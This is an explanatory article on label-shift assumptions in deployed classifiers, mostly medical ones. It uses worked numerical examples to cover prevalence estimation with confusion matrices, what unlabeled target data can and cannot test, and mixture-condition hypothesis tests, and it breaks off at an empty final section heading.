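# What unlabeled deployment data can and cannot reveal about label-shift violations

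## What does label shift assume, and why do deployed classifiers rely on it?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its developers train and test it on cases whose true classes they know. Its users then run it on a different population, where some classes may be more or less common. Label shift is the assumption that only the class frequencies have changed, while the cases within each class look as they did before. If the assumption is true, users can usually estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's outputs, without knowing the true class of any new case.

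Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the problem with an imagined clinic. In August a team trains a pneumonia detector on the past year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of the clinic's patients, but in January it flags 5%. The detector has not changed, so the X-rays must have changed. The staff cannot tell from the number of flags alone how many patients are ill, or whether the detector is still accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to miss it in doubtful cases.

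Often nobody has the true outcomes yet, so the clinic has labeled cases from last year but only unlabeled ones from last week. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes true labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". It also cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

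### What stays fixed

Source data are the labeled cases from the setting where developers built or validated the classifier. Target data are the cases from the setting where people use it, and they are unlabeled unless stated otherwise. An input is x, its true class is y, and p and q denote probabilities in the source and target, respectively. The class prior p(y) is the share of source cases in class y. If the two classes are diseased and healthy, the prior of the diseased class is the prevalence. The class-conditional distribution p(x | y) describes how often each input, or each classifier score, occurs among source cases whose true class is y.

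Label shift is then the assumption that

q(x | y) = p(x | y) for every class y, while q(y) may differ from p(y).

Its best-known rival, covariate shift, holds the opposite conditional fixed:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) for every input x, while q(x) may differ from p(x).

The two rarely hold together. By Bayes' rule, a higher prior for pneumonia raises the probability of pneumonia given any X-ray that leaves room for doubt, and covariate shift rules that out. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In an ordinary month a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic it is much stronger evidence, although pneumonia patients cough no more than they used to. (The applied literature is not always careful here. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of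 medical imaging AI*, define label shift with the probability of the label given the image held fixed, which is the covariate shift condition, though their method resamples cases by class, as the standard definition requires.)

The usual argument for label shift is causal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call a task anticausal when the class causes the input. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces a hand movement and then an image. They assume that the process leading from cause to effect carries no information about how common each cause is. So if people start writing more 7s, we have no reason to expect the shape of a 7 to change. Diagnosis also looks anticausal, because diseases cause symptoms. Weather forecasting does not, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*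 (2025) calls label shift incoherent in that setting.

This is an argument from plausibility. Schölkopf and colleagues write that their paper proves no theorems. Also, the lack of a reason to expect a change is weaker support than a positive reason to expect stability.

It can also be hard to tell which way the causation runs. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could well change a dermatologist's judgment that the lesion looks suspicious, so predicting that judgment is a causal task. In the pneumonia example, the labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician relied on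 the X-ray, the image helped cause the label, and the argument for label shift is much weaker.

The label-shift assumption holds by construction when someone builds a new dataset by selecting cases by class alone, because the cases within each class keep their old distribution. Developers of vision systems do this when they train on equal numbers of each class. Experimenters do it to simulate label shift, as Lipton and colleagues did by resampling handwritten digits and small photographs. Good results in such experiments show that an estimator works when label shift holds, but they are no evidence that it holds in a real clinic.

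### From predicted classes to prevalence

What makes the assumption so useful is a short derivation. Let ŷ be the class that a fixed classifier predicts for input x. The prediction depends on the true class only through the input. If the inputs within each true class have kept their distribution, so have the predictions:

q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y).

The overall rate of a predicted class is, by the law of total probability, its rate within each true class weighted by how common that class is:

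q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ | y) q(y), summed over the true classes y.

Putting the source rates in place of the unknown target rates gives the confusion-matrix identity:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y).

Users can estimate the left side by counting the classifier's predictions on unlabeled target data. Developers can measure p(ŷ | y) on held-out labeled source data. These rates make up the confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of each true class. Only the target priors q(y) remain unknown, and there is one equation for each class.

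Lipton and colleagues named the resulting estimator Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses the classifier's outputs without requiring any knowledge of its inner workings. They solve for importance weights, w(y) = q(y) / p(y), the target prior of each class divided by its source prior. Multiplying the weights by the source priors gives the target priors. Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible, which fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart at all. The classifier may be biased or inaccurate, and its probabilities need not be calibrated (that is, match observed frequencies). Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a precursor to the method in 1966.

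With two classes the algebra fits on a line or two. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier calls positive, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it calls positive. The identity becomes

positive rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence),

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (positive rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

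Suppose the pneumonia clinic's detector has a sensitivity of 80%. Prevalence and the flag rate are both 0.1% in the source data, so the false positive rate is about 0.02%. If label shift holds, January's 5% flag rate implies a prevalence of about 6.2%, so the suspicion that the true figure exceeds 5% is correct.

For example, a diagnostic score can be low, medium or high, and "high" counts as a positive call. In the source data, 20% of patients have the disease. Target A is a new population in which users know only how often each score occurs.

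| Score | Among the diseased | Among the healthy | Source, prevalence 0.20 | Target A, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The sensitivity is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.1. In target A the positive rate is 0.30, so the estimated prevalence is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40. The disease has become twice as common, though the positive rate has risen by only half. The importance weights are 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 for the diseased and 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 for the healthy. Label shift requires the target A column to be a mixture of the diseased and healthy columns, and a mixture of 40% diseased and 60% healthy reproduces the whole column, including the low and medium scores.

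The estimate from the same column is different under covariate shift, if the score is treated as the entire input. The probability of disease at each score is then assumed to stay as it was in the source, at about 0.03 for a low score, 0.27 for a medium one and 0.60 for a high one. This gives a prevalence in target A of only about 0.26. The gap between 0.26 and 0.40 comes entirely from the choice of assumption, since both calculations use the same unlabeled data.

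### What the correction is good for

An estimate of the new priors is useful for more than measuring disease prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns detecting early oesophageal cancer, lists three stages of deployment where a change in prevalence matters: recalibrating the model, setting the decision rule, and assessing performance.

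All three appear in the running example. At a prevalence of 0.40, the probability of disease given a medium score rises from 0.27 to 0.50, so the classifier's old probabilities are too low. A clinic that orders further tests above a probability of 0.40 should now order them for patients with medium scores. The classifier's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.78. Users can compute the new accuracy without target labels because the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same under label shift. Developers can also retrain the classifier on the source data, weighting each case by the importance weight of its class so that the data stand in for labeled target data.

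This advantage helps explain the method's popularity. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) calls the confusion-matrix approach the most widely adopted way to estimate the weights. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes expectation-maximization as the main alternative. It starts from the classifier's predicted probabilities, averages them over the target cases to get new priors, adjusts the probabilities to those priors, and repeats until the values stop changing. It uses more of the classifier's output but needs well-calibrated probabilities. Both methods assume label shift, so switching between them offers no protection if that assumption is false.

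Sampling error is a more ordinary problem. The formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate, here 0.5, so an error of one percentage point in the positive rate becomes an error of two points in the prevalence. The magnification is far greater when the classifier barely separates the classes. Li and colleagues built prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes meant to contain the true one 90% of the time, using estimated weights and only 100 source and 100 target cases. The sets contained the true class noticeably less than 90% of the time. More data reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct a false assumption. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting for prevalence when the images have also changed may drastically degrade a model's calibration.

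### A test for moved priors

Users may want to know whether anything has shifted before they correct for it, and the standard tool for this is a hypothesis test. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the user rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the user sets it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability of rejecting a false one, and it grows with the size of the change and the number of cases.

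The black-box shift detection test of Lipton and colleagues takes as its null hypothesis that the priors have not moved, that is, q(y) = p(y) for every class. The user can't observe q(y), but under label shift and with an invertible confusion matrix, the priors are equal exactly when the classifier predicts each class at the same rate in source and target. The user therefore compares those rates, which in the running example are 0.20 and 0.30 for the positive class. At a 5% false alarm rate, a standard comparison of two proportions would detect this difference a little more than a third of the time with 100 cases on each side, and about nine times in ten with 400.

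Lipton and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits. They split the images into training, validation and test sets of 20,000 each, deleted a fraction of the 5s from the training and validation sets, and trained a small neural network. When they deleted nothing, the test raised false alarms at the rate they had set. When they deleted half of the 5s, it had more power than a leading method that compared the raw images directly, and its power rose as the network trained for longer. Tests that compare raw images lose power because they must compare distributions over hundreds of pixels, while the classifier reduces each image to the information relevant to its class.

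None of this shows whether label shift holds, because the test assumes it. Suppose that in the running example the prevalence stays at 0.20, but a new scanner raises the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.225. The positive rate is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.225 × 0.80 = 0.30, the same as in target A, so the test rejects just as often. The formula returns a prevalence of 0.40, twice the true value. A rejection is good evidence that the outputs have changed, but it is evidence about the priors only if we assume label shift.

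A test that detects no change is not much reassurance either. Roschewitz and colleagues ran a version that compares the predicted probabilities for each class separately and adjusts for the number of comparisons. On X-rays and other medical images, it detected changes in prevalence better than their other detectors. But it detected fewer than 5% of the changes they made to the sex balance in chest X-ray data. In mammograms, with 250 target exams, it detected 25% of the changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the tests on image features detected at least 80%.

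### When prevalence does not move alone

Dolin and colleagues use seasonal flu as their example of label shift, and disease prevalence is the standard example in this literature. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that the label-shift assumption can fail even here. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatment protocols, the age of the infected and the genetic makeup of the virus.

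Chest CT scans show how this changes the diseased class. In *Dominant CT Patterns and Immune Responses during the Early Infection Phases*, 55% of patients with Delta or an earlier variant had lung lesions, against 33% of patients with Omicron, though the two groups also differed in how soon after onset they were scanned. *Comparative Analysis of Clinical and CT Findings in Patients with SARS-CoV-2* reports that pneumonia became less extensive and less typical in appearance from the original strain to Delta and again to Omicron, and mentions vaccination and a younger patient population as possible contributors. According to *Survey on chest CT findings in COVID-19 patients in Okinawa, Japan*, hospitals narrowed their criteria for CT during the Omicron wave, partly because too many people were infected to scan everyone, so the rise in infections itself helped change which patients were scanned.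 For a classifier trained on Delta-era scans, infections would have become more common, the disease milder and the selection of patients different, all in the same months.

The pattern also appears outside COVID-19, which may be an extreme case. In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity (one minus the false positive rate) in 8 of their meta-analyses, or 35%. They think the likely cause is something like the mix of mild and severe patients, which affects both prevalence and accuracy. The prevalence formula carries over both sensitivity and specificity from the source.

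The positive rate can fail to reveal the resulting error. Suppose in the running example prevalence doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 while a milder variant lowers sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.35. The positive rate is 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.20, the same as in the source. A test on the positive calls would reject no more often than its false alarm rate, and the formula would estimate prevalence at 0.20, half the true value.

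## What can unlabeled data check about label shift?

The test on positive rates assumes label shift. To check that assumption, users have to leave the target priors free and see whether any set of priors, combined with the old class-conditional distributions, reproduces the distribution of the new inputs. If none does, label shift is false.

### The mixture condition

The derivation of the confusion-matrix identity works for whole inputs as well as for predicted classes. Under label shift it gives

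q(x) = Σ p(x | y) q(y), summed over the classes y.

Again, only the priors q(y) are unknown. The mixture condition is the part of this equation that users can check without knowing the priors. It requires that there be some weights π(y), nonnegative and summing to one, for which

q(x) = Σ π(y) p(x | y) for every input x.

*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) describes the source and target as mixtures of the same components in different proportions.

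Users usually work with a summary z computed from the input, such as the predicted class, the score or a list of image features, rather than the whole input. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that if label shift holds for the inputs, it also holds for any summary, even one with a random element, provided that users compute it the same way in both populations. The mixture condition then holds with z in place of x.

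Label shift implies the mixture condition, so if no weights fit, either label shift is false or the target contains a class that the source lacks, since the derivation assumes both have the same classes. Finding weights that fit doesn't prove label shift, because label shift requires each class's distribution to stay the same, while the mixture condition constrains only the total. The classes can change in ways that leave the total a mixture of the old distributions, and the fitted weights can then differ from the true priors.

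A pass does establish label shift for the summary under the strong extra assumption that each class occupies its own region of the summary's values, with no overlap, in both source and target. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves this. Under this assumption, each region contains only one class, so if the totals match there, that class matches too. But a classifier based on these regions would make no errors, so users could count its predictions to get the class proportions. Checking that target classes have stayed in their regions would also require target labels, which nobody has.

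### Segments and simplexes

In the running example, label shift at a target prevalence of p requires the low, medium and high proportions to be

(0.7 − 0.6p, 0.2 + 0.1p, 0.1 + 0.5p).

As p rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along a straight line from the healthy distribution to the diseased one. All possible proportions of three scores form a triangle, and the target distributions consistent with label shift form a line segment inside it.

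Target A, with proportions (0.46, 0.24, 0.30), lies on the segment at p = 0.40. Target B, another unlabeled population, has proportions (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). Its low scores require p = 1/3, its medium scores p = −1 and its high scores p = 0.6. No single prevalence satisfies all three, so target B is off the segment and label shift does not hold there. The medium scores alone show this, because at least 20% of each class had a medium score in the source, so no mixture of the two classes can have only 10%.

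Eliminating p from the three expressions shows that the low share plus six times the medium share equals 1.90 for every permitted target.

| Population | Low | Medium | High | Low + 6 × medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy only, p = 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| Source, p = 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| Target A, p = 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.90 |
| Diseased only, p = 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
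| Target B, no p fits | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

A target can satisfy the equation and still be inconsistent with label shift. The proportions (0.04, 0.31, 0.65) also give 1.90, but they would require a prevalence of 1.1, which is impossible. They lie on the same straight line, beyond the end where everyone has the disease.

With three classes, the permitted targets usually form a triangle with one class-conditional distribution at each corner, and with four classes they usually form a tetrahedron. Such a shape is called a simplex. The mixture condition holds when the target lies inside the simplex or on its boundary.

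### Counting the testable restrictions

Suppose the summary has M possible values and there are K classes. The target proportions sum to one, so M − 1 of them are free to vary. The mixture weights also sum to one, so K − 1 of them are free. The target must therefore satisfy M − K equalities, and every weight must lie between 0 and 1. This count assumes that the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. In the running example, M is 3 and K is 2, so there is one equality, which is the equation above.

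A hard prediction gives only one of the K classes, so M equals K and there is no equality to test. If the confusion matrix is invertible, some set of weights reproduces any target prediction rates exactly. Users can check only whether those weights are possible priors. In the running example, the positive rate must lie between the false positive rate, 0.10, and the sensitivity, 0.60. Target B's positive rate of 0.40 passes this check, and the confusion-matrix formula converts it to a prevalence of 0.60.

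This range check gets weaker as the classifier gets better. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, any positive rate from 2% to 95% would pass, and with a perfect classifier, any positive rate at all would pass.

Predicted probabilities can provide a test of label shift only if users keep more of their distribution than the average, for example by sorting them into bins. Garg and colleagues describe a "soft" confusion matrix, which records the average probability that the classifier gives each class, for cases of each true class. This matrix is still K-by-K, so it gives only as many equations as unknowns and leaves none for a test.

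Label shift yields few testable equalities compared with the number of restrictions it imposes. It fixes M − 1 free proportions in each of K classes, for a total of K(M − 1) restrictions.

| Summary | Values M | Classes K | Restrictions under label shift | Equalities testable without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative call | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low, medium or high score | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
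| Score in ten bins | 10 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Hard prediction, ten classes | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| The same, each prediction split into confident and doubtful | 20 | 10 | 190 | 10 |

With two classes, there are always fewer than half as many testable equalities as restrictions, however fine the summary. With K classes, there are fewer than 1/K as many. A larger target sample makes failures of these equalities easier to detect, but it doesn't increase their number.

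### When are the fitted priors unique?

The mixture condition requires only that some set of weights fits. To read those weights as estimated priors, users also need to know that no other set fits equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed when the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, and that several sets of weights can fit when they are not. With two classes, linear independence means that the two distributions differ.

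With three classes, unlabeled data can more easily fail to determine the class shares. Suppose developers add mild disease to the running example as a third class, with scores (0.40, 0.25, 0.35), exactly halfway between the diseased and healthy distributions. Target A is still a mixture of 40% diseased and 60% healthy, but it is now also a mixture of 80% mild and 20% healthy. Every blend of these two mixtures fits equally well. The share of healthy patients could be anything from 20% to 60%, and more unlabeled data would not narrow that range.

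Label shift can still be tested, because the mild distribution lies on the old segment. The permitted targets are therefore the same as before, and target B still fails. In general, the number of equalities is M minus the number of linearly independent class distributions. Here only two of the three class distributions are linearly independent, so there are M minus two equalities.

When a classifier cannot distinguish certain classes, Lipton and colleagues suggest merging them. This gives up the separate frequencies of the merged classes but still allows accurate estimates for the rest. Merging is harmless when the merged classes have identical summary distributions. It is riskier in the example above, because the score distribution of a merged class of mild and severe disease depends on the proportion of its cases that are mild. If that proportion changes, the merged class violates label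 shift even though mild and severe disease each satisfy it separately.

Lipton and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb for soft predictions, that the matrix is invertible if the average predicted probability of each class is higher for cases of that class than for cases of any other class. The rule holds for two or three classes but can fail for four, as in the following confusion matrix.

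| Predicted class | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 | True class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The largest entry in every row is on the diagonal. Yet a population split evenly between classes 1 and 3 produces each prediction 25% of the time, and so does one split evenly between classes 2 and 4. The predictions therefore cannot distinguish these populations, even though they have no class in common. Checking the matrix itself is safer and requires only labeled source data.

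Near-dependence causes trouble too. Lecestre proves an inequality for any two sets of weights, β and β′, on the same class distributions:

distance between the two mixtures ≥ Δ / (2√2) × Σ |β(y) − β′(y)|.

The distance on the left is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ measures how well the classes separate. For any division of the classes into two groups, we can mix the classes within each group to make the two mixtures as alike as possible, then take the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Δ is the smallest such difference over all divisions. It is 0.6 in the two-class running example and falls to zero once the mild class is added. When Δ is large, two populations with very different priors must look different. When Δ is close to zero, the inequality gives almost no such guarantee,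 and sampling error may be enough to make the two populations indistinguishable.

For continuous summaries, changing a density at a few isolated points can make dependent functions formally independent without altering any probability. Garg and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of independence that ignores such changes.

### Label shift for the summary alone

Estimating prevalence doesn't require label shift on the whole input. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, define a weaker assumption, weak prior shift ("prior shift" is another name for label shift). For a chosen summary z, it requires that

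q(z | y) = p(z | y) for every class y.

Label shift on the inputs implies weak prior shift for every summary. Weak prior shift for one summary is not enough to imply label shift, because everything else about the input may change within a class.

Their ratio estimator works for any numerical summary of a two-class problem:

prevalence = (target mean − healthy mean) / (diseased mean − healthy mean).

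The healthy and diseased means come from labeled source data. If the summary is 1 for a positive call and 0 otherwise, this is the confusion-matrix formula. Vaz and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true prevalence as both samples grow, if weak prior shift holds, the two class means differ and the summary's variation is finite. For example, if low, medium and high scores count as 0, 1 and 2, the diseased mean is 1.5 and the healthy mean is 0.4. Target A has a mean of 0.84, so the estimate is (0.84 − 0.4) / (1.5 − 0.4) = 0.40, as before. Target B has a mean of 0.90, which gives a plausible estimate of 0.45. No mixture of the two classes fits target B, but the estimator can't detect this because a single mean leaves no equality to test.

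Target B shows why the choice of summary matters. Suppose its true prevalence is 0.60, with scores of (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) among the diseased and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) among the healthy, which together give target B's proportions. Within each class, the split between low and medium scores differs from the source, but the share of high scores is the same. Weak prior shift then fails for the three-value score but holds for the positive call, so the estimate of 0.60 from positive calls is correct. But the same proportions also fit a prevalence of 0.20, with scores of (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) among the diseased and (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) among the healthy. A user who switches to positive calls after target B fails the test therefore needs some outside reason to think that sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same as in the source.

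Weak prior shift for the score is enough to estimate prevalence, update the probability of disease at each score, and calculate the accuracy of decisions based on the score. It is not enough for retraining a model on reweighted source images, because the images within a class may have changed in ways that don't affect the score.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues make the same assumption about a representation, the internal features that a neural network computes from its input, and call this assumption generalized label shift. They argue that ordinary label shift clearly fails in most practical applications. If a model is trained on synthetic images and used on real ones, the two sets of images may not overlap at all. Images of handwritten digits from two collections may not overlap either, even if the digits' contours look roughly alike. The researchers hope to find features for which each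 class looks the same in both populations.

A summary can satisfy this weaker assumption without being useful for estimating prevalence. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that a constant summary, which gives every input the same value, always satisfies it. Such a summary carries no information about prevalence. If the true class is a function of the input, a perfect classifier also satisfies the assumption, and its predictions give the prevalence directly. Real summaries fall between these extremes, where the assumption can fail.

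*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) relaxes label shift to a condition it calls "invariant density ratio", under which the class distributions may change as long as the ratio between their densities at each input stays the same. For instance, if medium scores become much rarer in both classes by the same factor, a medium score is still as informative about the class as before. Target B is compatible with this condition at a prevalence of about 0.43. A prevalence estimate can therefore still be valid after label shift has failed, if this condition holds, but the condition leaves no equality to test. With two classes, a suitable common factor exists whenever the prevalence that makes the target data most probable lies strictly between 0 and 1.

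### Scores, features or raw inputs?

If the mixture condition holds for a detailed summary, it also holds, with the same weights, for every coarser summary computed from it. So a failure on the positive calls implies a failure on the scores, and a failure on the scores implies one on the raw inputs. The reverse is not true, as target B shows. With unlimited data, testing the raw inputs would therefore detect the most failures.

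With limited data they are often the worst. Aliakbarpour, Kumar and Rubinfeld (2019), in *Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions*, study how many samples it takes to tell whether a distribution over n values is a mixture of two others in unknown proportions, or at least a distance ε from every such mixture. They measure distance by adding up the absolute differences in probability. (Target B is about 0.27 from the nearest permitted target.) If the tester knows the two component distributions exactly, the number of samples grows as

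√n / ε².

If the tester has only samples from the components, as users of a classifier do, it grows as

√n / ε² + n^(2/3) / ε^(4/3).

No method can improve on these rates in general. They match the rates for testing whether two distributions are equal, so leaving the mixing proportion free increases the required sample size by at most a constant factor. The sample size grows with the number of possible values: going from 100 bins to 10,000 multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by about 22. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible values, and a test that treated them as unrelated would need more than 10^100 images. Practical tests on images have to assume that similar images can stand in for one another, or first reduce each image to a few features.

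Lipton and colleagues propose a check of the second kind. Users estimate the importance weights from the predicted classes, reweight the labeled source cases, and compare the reweighted cases with the target cases on any set of features. Under label shift, the two should differ only by sampling error. The check needs features beyond the predicted classes because the weights are already chosen to make the predicted classes match.

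Richer summaries can also improve the prevalence estimate. Vaz and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the ratio estimator's error when unlabeled target cases far outnumber labeled source cases. The error is small when the summary's class means are far apart and its values vary little within each class. For target A with 1,000 labeled source cases, the formula gives a typical error of about 3.0 percentage points for the positive calls and 2.1 for scores counted as 0, 1 and 2. In their experiments on five datasets, including breast cancer diagnosis and spam filtering, averaging predicted probabilities beat counting hard predictions in nearly every setting, though these experiments also created the label shift by resampling. The confusion-matrix method likewise has larger errors than a well-calibrated maximum-likelihood method, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the information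 lost when predictions are reduced to a confusion matrix.

A summary that is good for estimation may be poor for testing. Estimation favors summaries that separate the classes and discard everything else, while a test can only detect changes in what the summary records. Suppose a new scanner stamps a small mark on every image. A test on the raw images would fail, since no mixture of unmarked images contains marked ones. If the classifier ignores the mark, a test on its scores passes and the prevalence estimate is unaffected, but a model retrained on the old, unmarked images may respond to the mark. The binned score is the natural first choice for a user who only wants the prevalence, because the test then checks the same numbers that the estimate uses. A user who plans to retrain has reason to test the features as well.

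## How is the mixture condition tested on samples?

The mixture condition applies to exact distributions, but users have only samples. Even when label shift holds, the closest mixture will differ a little from the sample. For example, in 1,000 cases from target A, the low share plus six times the medium share will usually fall between about 1.75 and 2.05, not at exactly 1.90. A test must check whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

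Looking at plots is not enough to test the mixture condition. *Tests on components of density mixtures* (2009) studies the related problem of whether two unlabeled samples are mixtures of the same components. It shows simulated samples with identical components whose histograms look quite different because the proportions differ.

Most tests of the mixture condition follow the same recipe:

1. Estimate the target priors, assuming that label shift holds.
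2. Weight each labeled source case by the importance weight of its class.
3. Measure the distance between the reweighted source data and the target data.
4. Work out how large this distance would usually be if the mixture condition held, and reject the condition if the observed distance is among the largest 5%.

The last step is the hardest to get right, because the weights are themselves estimates.

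Unlabeled data can refute assumptions such as label shift, but the literature can give the impression that no test of the mixture condition exists. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) correctly states that such assumptions cannot be verified without target labels. Its example of "testing for label shift" is the test for moved priors, which assumes label shift.

### Target B with 1,000 cases

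An ordinary chi-square test is enough when the score takes three values. Suppose a user has 1,000 cases from target B, of which 500 have low scores, 100 medium and 400 high. We assume for now that the source proportions are known exactly. The prevalence that makes these counts most probable is about 0.43, which gives importance weights of 2.14 for diseased cases and 0.71 for healthy ones. The test compares the observed counts with those expected at that prevalence.

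| Score | Observed | Expected at prevalence 0.43 | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 443 | 7.4 |
| Medium | 100 | 243 | 84.0 |
| High | 400 | 314 | 23.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 114.8 |

Fitting the prevalence uses one of the two free proportions, which leaves one degree of freedom for the single testable equality. The threshold at a 5% false alarm rate is therefore 3.84. The statistic is about 115, far above the threshold, so the test rejects the mixture condition. Most of the statistic comes from the missing medium scores.

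Testing the equality directly gives the same answer. The low share plus six times the medium share is 1.90 for every mixture, but it is 1.10 in these data. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of this sum at the fitted prevalence is about 0.075, so the observed value is 10.7 standard errors below 1.90, and the square of 10.7 is about 115.

### A test for continuous scores

Continuous scores have no natural bins. Vaz and colleagues propose a test that compares whole cumulative distributions instead. A cumulative distribution F(t) is the share of cases with a value of at most t, and the Kolmogorov distance between two of them is the largest gap at any t. Their null hypothesis is the mixture condition for a numerical summary in a two-class problem. If F₁ and F₀ are the source distributions for the positive and negative class and F_target is the target distribution, their statistic T is the smallest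 distance that any prevalence p between 0 and 1 can achieve:

T = minimum over p of the distance between p F₁ + (1 − p) F₀ and F_target,

with all three distributions estimated from the samples. Users can choose other distances, but the Kolmogorov distance is the one that Vaz and colleagues suggest. For target B's proportions, the minimum is 0.073, at a prevalence of 0.45. That is slightly different from the 0.43 above, because the two methods measure misfit differently.

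The algorithm then works out how large T would be by chance:

1. Compute T for the real data.
2. Estimate the target prevalence, for example with the ratio estimator.
3. Estimate a smooth density for the summary in each source class. A kernel smoother does this by replacing each observed value with a small bump and adding up the bumps.
4. Draw an artificial labeled source sample from these densities, with as many positive and negative cases as the real one.
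5. Draw an artificial target sample of the same size as the real one from a mixture of the two densities at the estimated prevalence.
6. Compute T for the artificial data, searching over all prevalences again.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose T is at least as large as the real one.

(In the published algorithm the final inequality points the other way, which would produce small p-values when the fit is good. Anyone who copies it should reverse the sign.)

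The artificial target satisfies the mixture condition by construction, so the simulated distances come from sampling error alone. Step 6 repeats the search because the search on the real data also made T as small as possible. For the three-value score, users can draw directly from the source proportions, without smoothing. If those proportions are known exactly, about 95% of artificial samples of 1,000 cases give a T below 0.013, so target B's T of 0.073 is again far outside the range.

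The p-value is still approximate because it depends on estimates of the prevalence and densities, and too much smoothing can blur a narrow peak in the real scores.

Vaz and colleagues ran the test at a 5% false alarm rate on four families of distributions. Source prevalence was always 0.2 and target prevalence 0.6. The distribution of the positive class never changed, while a parameter γ set the target distribution of the negative class. N(a, 1) is a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation 1.

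| Family | Positive class, source and target | Negative class, source | Negative class, target | No violation at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | N(2, 1) | N(0, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 0 |
| Exponential | Exp(5) | Exp(1) | Exp(γ) | γ = 1 |
| Gaussian and exponential | Exp(1) | N(1, 1) | N(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |
| Beta | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |

When γ left the negative class unchanged, the test rejected at the intended 5% rate, even though prevalence had tripled. Vaz and colleagues also report high power whenever the summary's distribution differs between source and target. They must mean a difference beyond the one caused by the change in prevalence, since prevalence changed throughout.

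The power curves also dipped at some values of γ where the assumption was false. In the Gaussian family, setting γ to 2 gives the target's negative class the same distribution as the positive class. The target is then N(2, 1), which is a valid mixture with a prevalence of 1, so the test should not reject even though the true prevalence is 0.6.

Power also falls near such points, because the search over prevalences fits part of the drift as a change in prevalence. If γ moves from 0 to 0.5 in the Gaussian family, the target is about 0.08 from the source mixture at the true prevalence of 0.6, but within 0.03 of the mixture at a prevalence of about 0.7. The prevalence estimate is then off by about ten percentage points, and the test has to detect a distance of only 0.03.

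### Images and other high-dimensional inputs

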